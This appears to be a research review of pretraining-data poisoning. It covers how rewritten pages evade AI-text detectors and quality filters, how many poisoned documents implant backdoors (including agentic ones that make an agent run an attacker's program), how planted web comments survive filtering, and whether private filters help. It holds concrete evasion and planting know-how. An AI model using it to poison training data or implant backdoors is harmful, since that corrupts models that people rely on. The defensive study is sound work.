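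Training a detector on examples of the attack took fewer resources, but the defense was fragile. When Gu and colleagues retrained their RoBERTa detectors on 1,000 rewritten texts and 1,000 human ones, the attack's success rate fell to 12% in one domain and at most 1% in the other five. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 18.7 points, mostly because the essay detector dropped from 99.7% to 30.6%. The average loss in the other five domains was about 9 points, and the Reuters detector lost nothing. With only 200 examples, Meng and colleagues reduced one rewriting model's success rate to 11.0%, but a second model, trained in the same way with different random choices, got 71.2% of texts through the retrained detector. A detector trained on known rewrites therefore learns to recognize one rewriter's patterns rather than rewriting in general.

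Combining detectors helped less. Meng and colleagues averaged the scores of three detectors with different architectures, all trained on the same data, and the attack's success rate on a set of questions and answers fell only by half. They suspect that models trained on the same data share weaknesses.

### How far detectors can stand in for quality filters

Detectors and quality filters are built and used in similar ways. Many are pretrained encoders with a small output layer, they score a few hundred words at a time, and their users care about scores at one end of the scale. The evidence that paraphrasing steered by a classifier works better than plain paraphrasing, and that steering by several classifiers works better than steering by one, probably applies to both.

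But evading a detector is easier than passing a quality filter. A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate flags only texts that look extremely machine-like, so changing a text in almost any direction may be enough to evade it. A filter like FineWeb-Edu accepts only about the best tenth of pages, so an author has to move a page into a small region of accepted text, which is much harder. Success rates near 90% against detectors therefore don't predict success against quality filters. The 5% to 7% from the Wikipedia test, which used no steering, is the more relevant starting point, and nobody knows how far steering would raise it.

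Detectors and quality filters can also reward opposite changes to a text. Machine-written text is usually easy for a language model to predict, so evading a detector tends to mean making the text less predictable. The rewrites by the model that Ranganath and Ramesh trained were more than five times as surprising to GPT-2, an older language model, as the originals. Some quality filters keep the pages that a language model predicts well, and these would probably score such rewrites lower. Plain paraphrasing made the texts in the study by Cheng and colleagues more predictable, so it might help against that type of quality filter even though it did little against most detectors.

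All detectors try to recognize human writing, and whether a person wrote a text is a matter of fact, whereas the developers of each quality filter choose what counts as good. The Reuters failure arose between detectors that shared a definition and differed only in their examples of it. Quality filters differ in both their definitions and their examples, so a rewrite has more ways to pass one and fail another.

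### How four quality filters rank exam questions

An experiment by Godey and colleagues suggests how large that room is. They hid 35 questions from AI benchmarks among 99,965 ordinary FineWeb pages and had four quality classifiers rank all 100,000 documents. Fifteen questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering academic subjects; ten from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; and ten from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Each question was a separate page that included its solution.

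The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K question in the top 5% of documents, and FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them high. Gaperon's own classifier did not move them up much. The fourth, a fastText classifier that the Allen Institute used for its first OLMo models, was also less useful than DCLM's for training models efficiently. The team observed that the more useful classifiers generally ranked the questions higher.

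Godey and colleagues trace the differences to the training labels. DCLM's instructions and answers closely resemble solved exam problems, and the FineWeb-Edu labels give high scores to school material. For Gaperon, the labelling model scored text on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and general usefulness, and none of these criteria favours a question followed by its answer.

This comparison was not an attack, and each benchmark's ranking is based on only 10 or 15 of the 35 documents. It also can't separate the effects of format and content, because the documents are both laid out as questions and full of academic material. A developer could separate them by writing the same facts once as prose and once as a solved problem, then scoring both versions with all four classifiers. Until someone does, turning a page into questions and answers would probably raise its DCLM score, raise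 its FineWeb-Edu score somewhat and do little for its Gaperon score. Clear, orderly prose like Wikipedia's might transfer more widely, because Gaperon's and FineWeb-Edu's criteria both reward coherence.

Godey and colleagues calculate that keeping only the top 5% of pages by DCLM score would make leaked exam questions about 20 times as common in the training data as on the web. With the looser threshold used for OLMo 2, which about two thirds of the web text passed, the same ranking could make them at most about 1.5 times as common. The team found exact copies of 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data, but only 1% in the first OLMo's. The filter can hardly explain so large a difference unless the underlying web text also changed.

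## From a transfer rate to documents in a training corpus

A transfer rate is a share of a set of texts. A developer also needs to know how many planted documents end up in the training corpus, which depends on how many pages someone plants:

admitted documents = N · c · p

N is the number of planted pages, c is the share that the crawler collects and the text extractor keeps, and p is the share of those that the filter passes. The pass rate p differs from the transfer rate because it also counts any pages that never fooled the surrogate and any that the target would have passed unchanged. A filter that passes 1% admits 100 pages out of 10,000 and 10,000 out of a million. Whether either number is dangerous depends on how many documents it takes to change a model's behaviour.

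### The 250-document result

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on this question. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. They trained 72 models in total, with three random seeds for each set-up.

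Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model that had learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise. The team measured the perplexity of the model's output, which is high when text is hard to predict, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

With 100 documents the attack failed on every model. With 250 it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The larger models' extra clean text did not weaken the attack. Since the team tried only three counts, the minimum for this behaviour could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

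Producing gibberish after a rare phrase is simple to learn and does limited harm. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data when the team taught a partly trained model to switch from English to German, and when they poisoned the later fine-tuning stage so that a model would comply with harmful requests. However, the language switch slowly weakened as training continued on clean text, and the team did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the training that turns a model into an assistant. In its summary of the study, Anthropic calls the behaviours low-stakes and leaves open whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

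A later experiment suggests that 250 documents is far too few for at least one harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted documents meant to make an AI agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They then gave the models ordinary, clean assistant training. They counted an attack as a success if at least one of 32 attempts at a prompt produced the command.

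With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was 0.0% at every model size tested, and with 2,500 it was at most 1.4%. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 500,000 documents, the rate reached 92.7% for the largest model with an ordinary file path as the trigger, and 10.5% with a rare string. The number of poisoned documents did not determine the success rate either. With the rare string, 50,000 documents gave rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% on models of three sizes, though each figure comes from a single run.

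The minimum number of poisoned examples also varies between models. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), one model needed about 500 to learn a language-switching backdoor, while another needed a few thousand.

Researchers studying general damage to a model's quality look at the share of poisoned text instead of the count. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that the loss of quality grows roughly as a power of that share. A filter lowers the share less than the count because it also discards ordinary pages. A filter that keeps 10% of ordinary pages and 6% of planted ones removes 94% of the planted pages but lowers their share of the corpus by only about 40%.

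So 250 documents is a cautious benchmark. A developer who stays below it has some evidence of safety against the simplest backdoors and a good margin of safety against the one harmful behaviour that Hu and colleagues tested.

### An illustrative calculation with two filters

All the numbers in this example except the benchmark of 250 are invented. Suppose 10,000 planted pages reach a filter. The filter must admit fewer than 2.5% of them to keep the count below 250. If restyling moved planted pages over the threshold as often as it moved ordinary ones, about 5% to 7% of the time, the filter would admit 500 to 700.

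Now suppose that the developer adds a second filter and that each filter admits 10% of the planted pages. If their decisions are independent, 1% of the pages pass both. But if the second filter passes 60% of the pages that passed the first, 6% get through. The result also depends on whether a page must pass both filters or only one:

| Rule | Independent filters | Second passes 60% of what passed the first |
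|---|---|---|
| Page must pass both | 1%, or 100 pages | 6%, or 600 pages |
| Page must pass at least one | 19%, or 1,900 pages | 14%, or 1,400 pages |

Under the first rule, the count reaches 250 once the second filter passes a quarter of the documents that passed the first. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 between the two filters' decisions (0 means independent, 1 means identical), so even weakly correlated filters can let the count reach 250.

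Public filters overlap, though it is hard to say by how much. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared the pages that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one crawl. The lists of the 1,000 websites that contributed the most pages to each selection had 368 sites in common. That is a lot of overlap given how many websites there are, but the classifiers also differ in which pages they rate highly. NVIDIA used this difference to find more good pages, which is closer to the second rule in the table than the first.

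*Edu-QuRating* (2026) reports correlations of 0.042 to 0.326 between the FineWeb-Edu score and six other scores for educational quality. All the text had already passed the FineWeb-Edu filter, which removes the bad pages that most scores would agree on. The correlations on unfiltered web text are therefore probably higher.

Both comparisons used ordinary pages. An author who optimizes pages against one filter chooses those that pass it, and the second filter could pass those pages more or less often than ordinary ones. A developer has to measure that rate directly on planted pages.

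Confirming a low pass rate takes many test pages. If a filter rejects all n test pages, its true pass rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A developer would need 120 rejections in a row to show a rate under 2.5%. Against a million planted pages, the rate would have to be under 0.025%, which would take 12,000 rejections in a row to show. The test pages also need to be varied. If one author makes 10,000 pages from a single template, the filter may accept nearly all of them or nearly none, and an average rate is a poor guide to which will happen.

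### Pass rates for text that people have already planted

Some website owners deliberately serve bad text to AI crawlers, so researchers can measure pass rates on real planted text. For *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from Poison Fountain, a service that generates fluent text and code with deliberate errors. In a sample checked by hand, about 70% of the text documents contained at least one error. The team ran the 968 text responses through their own reconstructions of three public filtering pipelines. The last column applies each rate to 10,000 pages.

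| Pipeline | Share admitted | Out of 10,000 pages |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 0.1% | 10 |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 1,300 |
| C4, an older web corpus cleaned by rules | 50.8% | 5,080 |

The DCLM figure is based on a single admitted text, so the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%, or 60 pages in 10,000, which is still well under 250.

The DCLM classifier contributed little to this protection. When Zhang and colleagues used it alone, it accepted 42.6% of the Poison Fountain texts, compared with 11.2% of ordinary English pages. Most removals came from a rule that requires most words in a document to contain a letter. Much of the planted text looked like technical documentation, and the rule removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. A developer who dropped the rule to keep more manuals would lose most of the protection, even with the same classifier.

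None of these texts was optimized against a classifier, so the rates don't measure transfer, but they do show how much the number admitted can vary for the same planted text.

The crawler also limits the count. Over six months, Common Crawl stored 564 distinct documents from three websites that openly served such material. Zhang and colleagues also searched the released FineWeb dataset for planted text. Two of the crawls that FineWeb used had captured 36 pages from a site running Nepenthes, a tool that traps crawlers in endless machine-made pages, and one of those pages was in FineWeb. The team's reconstructed pipeline kept 3.0% of such pages, so about one of the 36 would be expected to remain. A single page is weak evidence, but it suggests that the simulated rates are realistic.

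### Comments on other people's websites

An outsider can plant text without running a website, because many sites let visitors post comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues estimated how often such comments would reach a training corpus. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl for comment sections. To avoid posting on real sites, they replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages with their own, which averaged 37.5 words. They then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, the training data of Olmo 3.

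| Stage | Share that gets through | Left from 1,000,000 web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Page has comments | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Inserted comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes language filters | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

About 0.13% gets through the whole chain. Removing duplicate documents made no further difference, probably because the text around each comment differed. Advertisements did not work for the attacker because crawlers almost never capture their text.

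Graf and colleagues conclude that an attacker would need to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 documents into a corpus. This overstates the work in one way, because only 3.4% of all web pages have comments and an attacker can skip the rest. About 4% of the comments that appear on a page reach the corpus, so getting 250 documents admitted would take roughly 6,300 such comments. Moderation and login requirements would raise the number of attempts.

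A more serious problem is that the comments are much shorter than the poisoned documents in the 250-document experiment. Those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50. The 250 comments would therefore contain about 3% as many tokens as the 250 documents, and nobody has shown that this is enough even to produce gibberish.

Graf and colleagues' own training runs suggest that it takes many more. They trained small models on text that included comments favouring one company over a rival. At their lowest dose, 0.001% of the training tokens, the 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% without poison. After ordinary assistant training, the difference was only 2.3 points. That dose equals about 10,000 comments in the corpus. At the measured survival rate, someone would have to post about 260,000 comments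 to get that many into it.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In one test, 1.2% of gibberish insertions survived the rewriting, compared with 65.3% of claims that one company was better than another. The attack in the 250-document result used gibberish insertions, so it is among the easiest to remove.

The estimate is based entirely on one open pipeline and simulated insertions. Pass rates in the Poison Fountain test ranged from 0.1% to 50.8%, which is a reason not to apply the estimate to other pipelines.

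### Why a page-level score can miss a short insertion

Most quality filters give one score to a whole page, so a short comment has little influence on it. In a fastText filter, the score before the logistic function is close to an average over the words. Take an article of n words with an average of a, and insert k words with an average of b:

new average = (n · a + k · b) / (n + k)

Suppose the article has 1,000 words and averages +2 per word, the inserted comment has 37 words and averages −6, and the filter accepts any average above 0. The new average is about +1.7, so the page still passes, although the filter would reject the comment by itself. A comment with the same average would have to be longer than about 330 words to get the page rejected.

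An encoder filter may not process the comment. The encoder in the three public filters that Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz tested takes at most 512 tokens, so if a developer truncates longer pages at that limit, the filter never scores a comment below a long article. Filters that score a long page in chunks and average the results do include the comment, but averaging dilutes its effect, as it does in fastText.

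This is a different failure from transfer. An adversarial document that transfers gets the wrong score from the target, but a good article with an inserted comment may get the right one. The comment's author needs no surrogate or optimization, only a good page that accepts comments. A filter with a different seed, encoder or set of labels would probably accept the page too, because the page is good. Two such filters would make highly correlated decisions about these insertions even if they shared nothing in their training.

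Graf and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones, so whether a planted comment survived depended mostly on the page around it. The team also had a language model revise comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival. One page passed with a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia. The quality classifier scored the page at only 0.003, but the threshold for its topic was 0.00001.

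Developers can reduce this risk by removing comments before extracting the text or by filtering them separately from the article, as Graf and colleagues suggest. A line-by-line filter, like the one used for FinerWeb-10BT, would also score the comment separately. With separate scoring, the comment's score would depend on the planted text itself, so an author would again have a reason to optimize that text against a surrogate.

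## Does training a private filter protect a developer?

A developer who trains a filter and keeps it private stops outsiders from optimizing pages against it directly. The argument that this makes the developer safer has four premises:

1. Outsiders can optimize a page only against classifiers they can run.
2. The private filter differs from public ones in ways that reduce transfer.
3. The pages that still get through are too few to matter.
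4. The private filter does its ordinary job, choosing good training text, as well as a public one.

### What outsiders can run

The premise that outsiders lack access to a private filter is mostly sound. Graf and colleagues assume an outsider who can run publicly released filtering tools but has no access to the developer's code, data or model weights. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) calls a machine learning system "invisible" if ordinary users may not know whether it acted, when or why. A training-data filter is an extreme case because the author of a web page never sees the filter's decision, and the model trained on the page may come out many months later. This rules out every attack that needs the target's outputs, including some of the most successful attacks on text classifiers.

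An outsider can build a surrogate instead of downloading one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes this as the typical transfer attack in its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning. Some researchers trained several surrogates without querying the target. NIST's real-world example is of researchers who got past the security company Proofpoint's email filter by training a copy of it. An email filter is easier to copy than a training-data filter, because anyone can send messages to an account and see which ones arrive.

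Keeping a filter private also requires keeping the filtered corpus private. If the developer releases the corpus, anyone can compare it with the Common Crawl pages it came from, label each page as kept or discarded, and train a copy of the filter on those labels. The Turkish project MoganBert-TR made a close copy of its own encoder by training a fastText model on such labels. An outsider's labels would be noisier, because rules and duplicate removal also discard pages, but there would be far more of them.

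Outsiders may not need a classifier to get bad documents past a developer's filter. The erroneous texts that Zhang and colleagues collected from Poison Fountain were not optimized against any filter, yet the DCLM classifier accepted them almost four times as often as ordinary pages. About 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain contained invented facts, misused interfaces or broken logic, but 93.6% of the samples passed a public pipeline for cleaning code, compared with 95.0% of real source code. In another test, a small change in punctuation raised the share of machine-made trap pages that survived cleaning from 16.4% to 91.9%.

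Criminals also seem to use simple methods to evade filters. NIST describes a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images rather than by optimization. Keeping a filter private does not help against crude changes like these if they exploit a weakness that most filters share.

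### Which differences reduce transfer

The table ranks the changes a developer can make, from least to most protective. The order of the first three comes from measurements on older text classifiers. The higher ranking of the last two is based mainly on reasoning about how filters learn.

| Change | Against word and character edits | Against rewritten pages | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed | Weak, and almost useless with a frozen encoder | Probably none | Good |
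| New architecture | Moderate against a simple attack, slight against a stronger one | Probably little | Good for older models |
| New tokenization | The largest effect of any design change, but also slight against the stronger attack | Probably none, because the page is ordinary text | Good for older models |
| New labels or criteria | Small if the new filter still relies on the same cues | Probably the most useful single change | Indirect |
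| No public ancestors | Denies outsiders the encoder, labelling model and data | Useful if it leads to different criteria | Thin |

A classifier trained on new labels under the old criteria learns most of the same associations, but a new definition of a good page changes which pages the filter accepts. The new definition matters most against an author who rewrites the whole page, because that author then has to guess what the developer values.

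Training a filter without building on public models ranks highest because it can include all the other changes. The closest tested case, Google's Perspective toxicity service, had no clear advantage in the test by Rusert and colleagues. An independent quality filter may do better, since toxicity is a task where attacks transfer relatively easily, but nobody has measured this.

Few private filters are independent in this sense. Emami Gohari and colleagues at IBM trained their own fastText classifier for GneissWeb, but they took 190,000 of its 200,000 good examples from Cosmopedia, an open dataset written by the language model Mixtral. A larger Mixtral model scored the other 10,000 and all 200,000 bad examples, using a prompt similar to FineWeb-Edu's. Someone who guessed this recipe could build a similar filter without seeing IBM's. A developer who wants the full benefit would have to write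 new criteria, label pages with people or an unreleased model, and perhaps pretrain an encoder, which takes much more compute than fitting a new layer to a public one.

### How many pages get through

Even a public filter stops much of the adversarial text that nobody has disguised. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes poisoned training texts that gave a language model a hidden behaviour but were not designed to look natural. NVIDIA's public quality classifier rated all of them low quality. Further work could make such texts harder to spot, according to the paper. A private filter adds protection only against attackers who disguise their texts.

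A private filter multiplies the number of pages those authors need to plant. If it passes a fifth as many of their pages as a public filter does, they need to plant five times as many for the same result. The premise that too few pages get through can therefore hold for a lone author but not for a large campaign, even when the filter and transfer rate are the same.

Researchers disagree about whether making an attack take more time, work or money counts as security. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that this is the whole purpose of security measures, since anyone with enough resources can beat any system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that if one defence takes one second to break and another takes ten, the one that takes ten seconds is no more robust. The two positions concern different parts of the attacker's effort. Optimizing a page takes a few seconds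 or minutes of computing, so making it ten times slower deters almost nobody. Planting a page on a site that crawlers visit takes work or money each time, and a private filter raises the total work or money needed.

Even with a private filter, the attacker's total cost may be small. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that buying expired web domains would have let an attacker poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 of its 400 million captioned images, for about $60. If a filter cut the attacker's success rate to a fifth and domain prices stayed the same, the same result would cost about $300. The example involves images and a weakness that a text filter would not address, so it shows only how cheap large-scale planting can be.

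Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that optimizing adversarial examples takes less work than building a tool that produces varied attacks with no recognizable marks. A private filter makes only the optimization less effective. Checks for many similar pages, or for many pages from newly bought domains, would make it harder to build such a tool.

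### Whether a private filter chooses text as well

IBM's GneissWeb dataset is encouraging evidence that developers can build good filters themselves. Models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on GneissWeb scored an average of 2.73 points higher over 11 benchmarks than those trained on FineWeb, and 1.75 points higher over 20 benchmarks. But IBM's pipeline also removed repeated passages and used the public DCLM classifier alongside its own, while FineWeb had been cleaned only by rules. The comparison therefore doesn't show how IBM's classifier alone would perform against a public one.

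In the Gaperon project, Godey and colleagues found that text chosen by their own classifier did about as well as FineWeb-Edu, even though the two filters scored exam questions differently. In this case, a private filter could be different and still roughly as useful.

However, a developer who picks unusual criteria so that outsiders cannot guess them may also pick worse ones. In the DCLM experiments, Wikipedia articles worked much less well as positive examples than the best mix did. Careful testing could also push developers towards similar criteria, which would help attacks transfer. Gaperon suggests that there is some room to differ, but nobody knows how much.

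### The debate over secrecy

In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a cipher system should not need to be secret and should cause no trouble if an enemy captures it. Security researchers still treat this as a basic principle. Bellovin and Bush (2002) defend it on practical grounds in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous*, noting that open discussion of algorithms has repeatedly exposed weaknesses that the designers missed.

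Public filters have benefited from outside testing. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz could measure how Wikipedia-style rewriting affects three filters because they could download all three. A private filter may be vulnerable to the same rewriting, but only its owner could find out. The owner may not test for it, and nobody outside will report that a bad page got through.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, apply the principle to classifiers. They accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as with an encryption key. The secret should be easy to replace if it leaks, and people should not be able to extract it by querying the system.

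A private filter is hard to replace effectively. Changing the seed takes little work but barely changes the filter's decisions. Changing the criteria means relabelling pages and refiltering the whole crawl, and it doesn't help models that have already been trained. Outsiders can't query a private filter, which helps protect it from extraction as long as the developer doesn't publish the corpus.

A more important difference between a filter and an encryption key is that an attacker doesn't need to guess the filter exactly. An almost correct guess will get most of their pages through, though it would be useless against encryption. There are also vast numbers of equally good keys, but probably few kinds of good filter.

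The best argument for secrecy starts with the fact that outsiders can't see a training-data filter's outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients* says that a convincing test should assume the attacker knows the architecture and training method and can query the model, but the last assumption is unrealistic for a filter that runs inside a developer's pipeline. In the opinion piece *Obscurity is the only security*, Wilkins argues that defenders should use obscurity everywhere as an extra layer while still showing auditors all the details. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs's objection to systems that need secrecy. NIST similarly allows that releasing less information about generative models and limiting queries may make attacks harder, though legitimate users would be somewhat worse off.

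Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much one kind of secrecy protects a model. They ran nine transfer attacks against 181 image classifiers. Some of the classifiers were defended, meaning built to resist attacks, and the attacker could use either a defended or an undefended classifier as a surrogate. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the targets lost on two standard image collections.

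| Target | CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | ImageNet, undefended surrogate | ImageNet, defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| Defended | 2.5 | 8.1 | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were the same kind of model, so a developer can gain by hiding which kind it uses. To measure this gain, Fenaux and colleagues compared a game in which both sides choose in secret with one in which the attacker sees the developer's choice first. Seeing the choice first gave the attacker an average gain of 0.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet. When the attacker could also pick the best of the nine attacks, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

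The gains from secrecy are tiny. On CIFAR-10, the defended classifiers made fewer errors under attack whichever surrogate the attacker used, so an attacker could guess that the developer would choose the defence. The defence itself helped far more than hiding it. Against a matching surrogate, undefended classifiers lost 71.4 points and defended ones lost 8.1, although the defended ones also made about twice as many errors on ordinary images. The experiment used images and hid only whether the classifier was defended. The developer of a private text filter hides much more, so secrecy could help more there.

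Developers who publish their filters have talked more about access than security. Emami Gohari and colleagues write that the training data of leading models is closed to the public, with little information about how it was made, and that this led others to build open datasets. IBM released the toolkit it used to prepare GneissWeb. Developers who withhold their filters have said less about why. NIST notes that few developers publish key details even about their data sources, so outsiders can't easily tell whether they are worried about attackers, competitors or lawsuits.

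### A test that a developer can run

A developer can measure how much a private filter protects, because the developer has both the public filters and the private one. The test compares each page with its own unmodified version:

1. Collect a few thousand varied pages that the filter should reject.
2. Make several changed versions of each page: one optimized against each public filter, one against several filters together, and one restyled without using any filter. Have people read a sample to check that the changed pages still deserve rejection.
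3. Run the originals and the changed versions through the private filter at the threshold that the developer actually uses, and then at a stricter and a looser one.
4. Record for each page whether the original passed and whether the changed version passed.

The main result is the difference between the two pass rates at the working threshold:

difference = (b − c) / n

Here n is the number of pages, b is the number that pass only after the change, and c is the number that pass only before it. The standard error, which shows how far chance could move the result, is:

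standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)² / n ) / n

Suppose a developer tests 2,000 pages. Thirty pass in both versions, 10 pass only before the change, and 130 pass only after it. The pass rate rises from 2% to 8%, a difference of 6 points. The standard error is about 0.58 points, so the true difference is probably between 4.9 and 7.1 points. A rise in the average score would not show how many more pages pass.

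The developer should repeat the test on the whole pipeline because, as Apruzzese and colleagues point out, a model is only one part of a larger system. Other rules may catch pages the classifier passes, or discard good pages it would have kept.

A low pass rate can also mean that the attack was poor. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) suggests asking whether the test would have found adversarial inputs if they existed. The defences that its researchers expected to hide weaknesses from standard tests had high measured accuracy, but their true accuracy under attack was near zero. Carlini and colleagues likewise consider tests to be of very limited use if the attacks were not adapted to the defence.

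So the developer should add two harder conditions, one with pages optimized against a retrained copy of the private filter and one with pages optimized against the filter itself. The pass rates below are invented.

| Pages optimized against | What the outsider would need to know | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | 2% |
| Public filters | Only what is public | 8% |
| A copy trained from the same recipe | The private filter's recipe | 35% |
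| The private filter | The filter itself | 60% |

In this example, secrecy lowers the pass rate from 60% to 8%, but leaking the recipe would remove about half of that protection. If the direct attack had also reached only 8%, the developer would need to test that attack on a public filter known to be easy to fool. Success there would suggest that the private filter is robust, and failure would suggest that the attack is weak.

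A developer who has trained a filter to resist attacks should also test it with surrogates trained in the same way. Fenaux and colleagues found that testing only with undefended surrogates understated the damage to defended image classifiers by a factor of up to 3.73.

### Adversarial training

If the test shows that too many pages get through, the developer can use adversarial training, which means adding adversarial documents to the training data with their correct labels. NIST lists it among the three most promising defences, but warns that it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes more computing.

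Zhu and colleagues tried adversarial training on toxicity classifiers, using the texts in TaeBench. They trained one DistilBERT classifier on 1.48 million ordinary Jigsaw comments, and others on the same comments plus up to about 199,000 adversarial texts. They then tested the classifiers on 38,539 other adversarial toxic texts and 1,575 harmless texts that attacks had altered to look toxic.

| Added to the training data | Toxic adversarial texts missed | Harmless adversarial texts flagged | F1 on ordinary comments |
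|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.99% | 56.38% | 81.38% |
| Toxic adversarial texts | 14.58% | 75.05% | 80.41% |
| Toxic and harmless adversarial texts | 12.66% | 65.52% | 81.87% |
| The same, with the harmless texts repeated for balance | 16.29% | 53.02% | 82.04% |

Adding toxic adversarial texts to the training data cut the classifier's miss rate by 60 percentage points and hardly changed its performance on ordinary comments. The classifier also flagged many more harmless altered texts, probably because it had learned to treat signs of alteration as signs of toxicity. Repeating the harmless examples in the training data fixed this. The false alarm rate ended slightly below its starting level, and the miss rate stayed close to 16%.

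The TaeBench quality checks contributed little to this result. When Zhu and colleagues added the same number of unfiltered adversarial texts, the miss rate fell to 16.55%, only 2 percentage points higher than with the filtered texts.

The improvement is described as robustness against unseen attacks, but only the texts were new. The same 25 recipes and the same surrogates produced both the training and test texts, so the classifier could have learned patterns specific to those recipes. None of the figures comes from a new attack on the retrained classifier. The work on AI-text detectors is a reason for caution, because a detector retrained on one rewriter's output still missed most texts from a second, nearly identical rewriter.

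Zhu and colleagues also retrained Detoxify. Its miss rate fell from 54.28% to 23.25%, a smaller improvement than DistilBERT's. Its false alarm rate on altered harmless texts rose from 1.59% to 23.02%, but only to 3.97% with the balanced data. These percentages match 2, 29 and 5 texts out of 126, the size of the harmless set made from tweets. The last two cannot come from a set of 1,575, so Detoxify's false alarm rates are probably based on only those 126 texts.

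For a quality filter, the equivalent would be to add restyled bad pages, labelled as bad, to the training data. The DistilBERT results suggest also adding restyled good pages labelled as good. Otherwise the filter might learn to reject the encyclopedic style itself, along with much of the text that the developer wants to keep.
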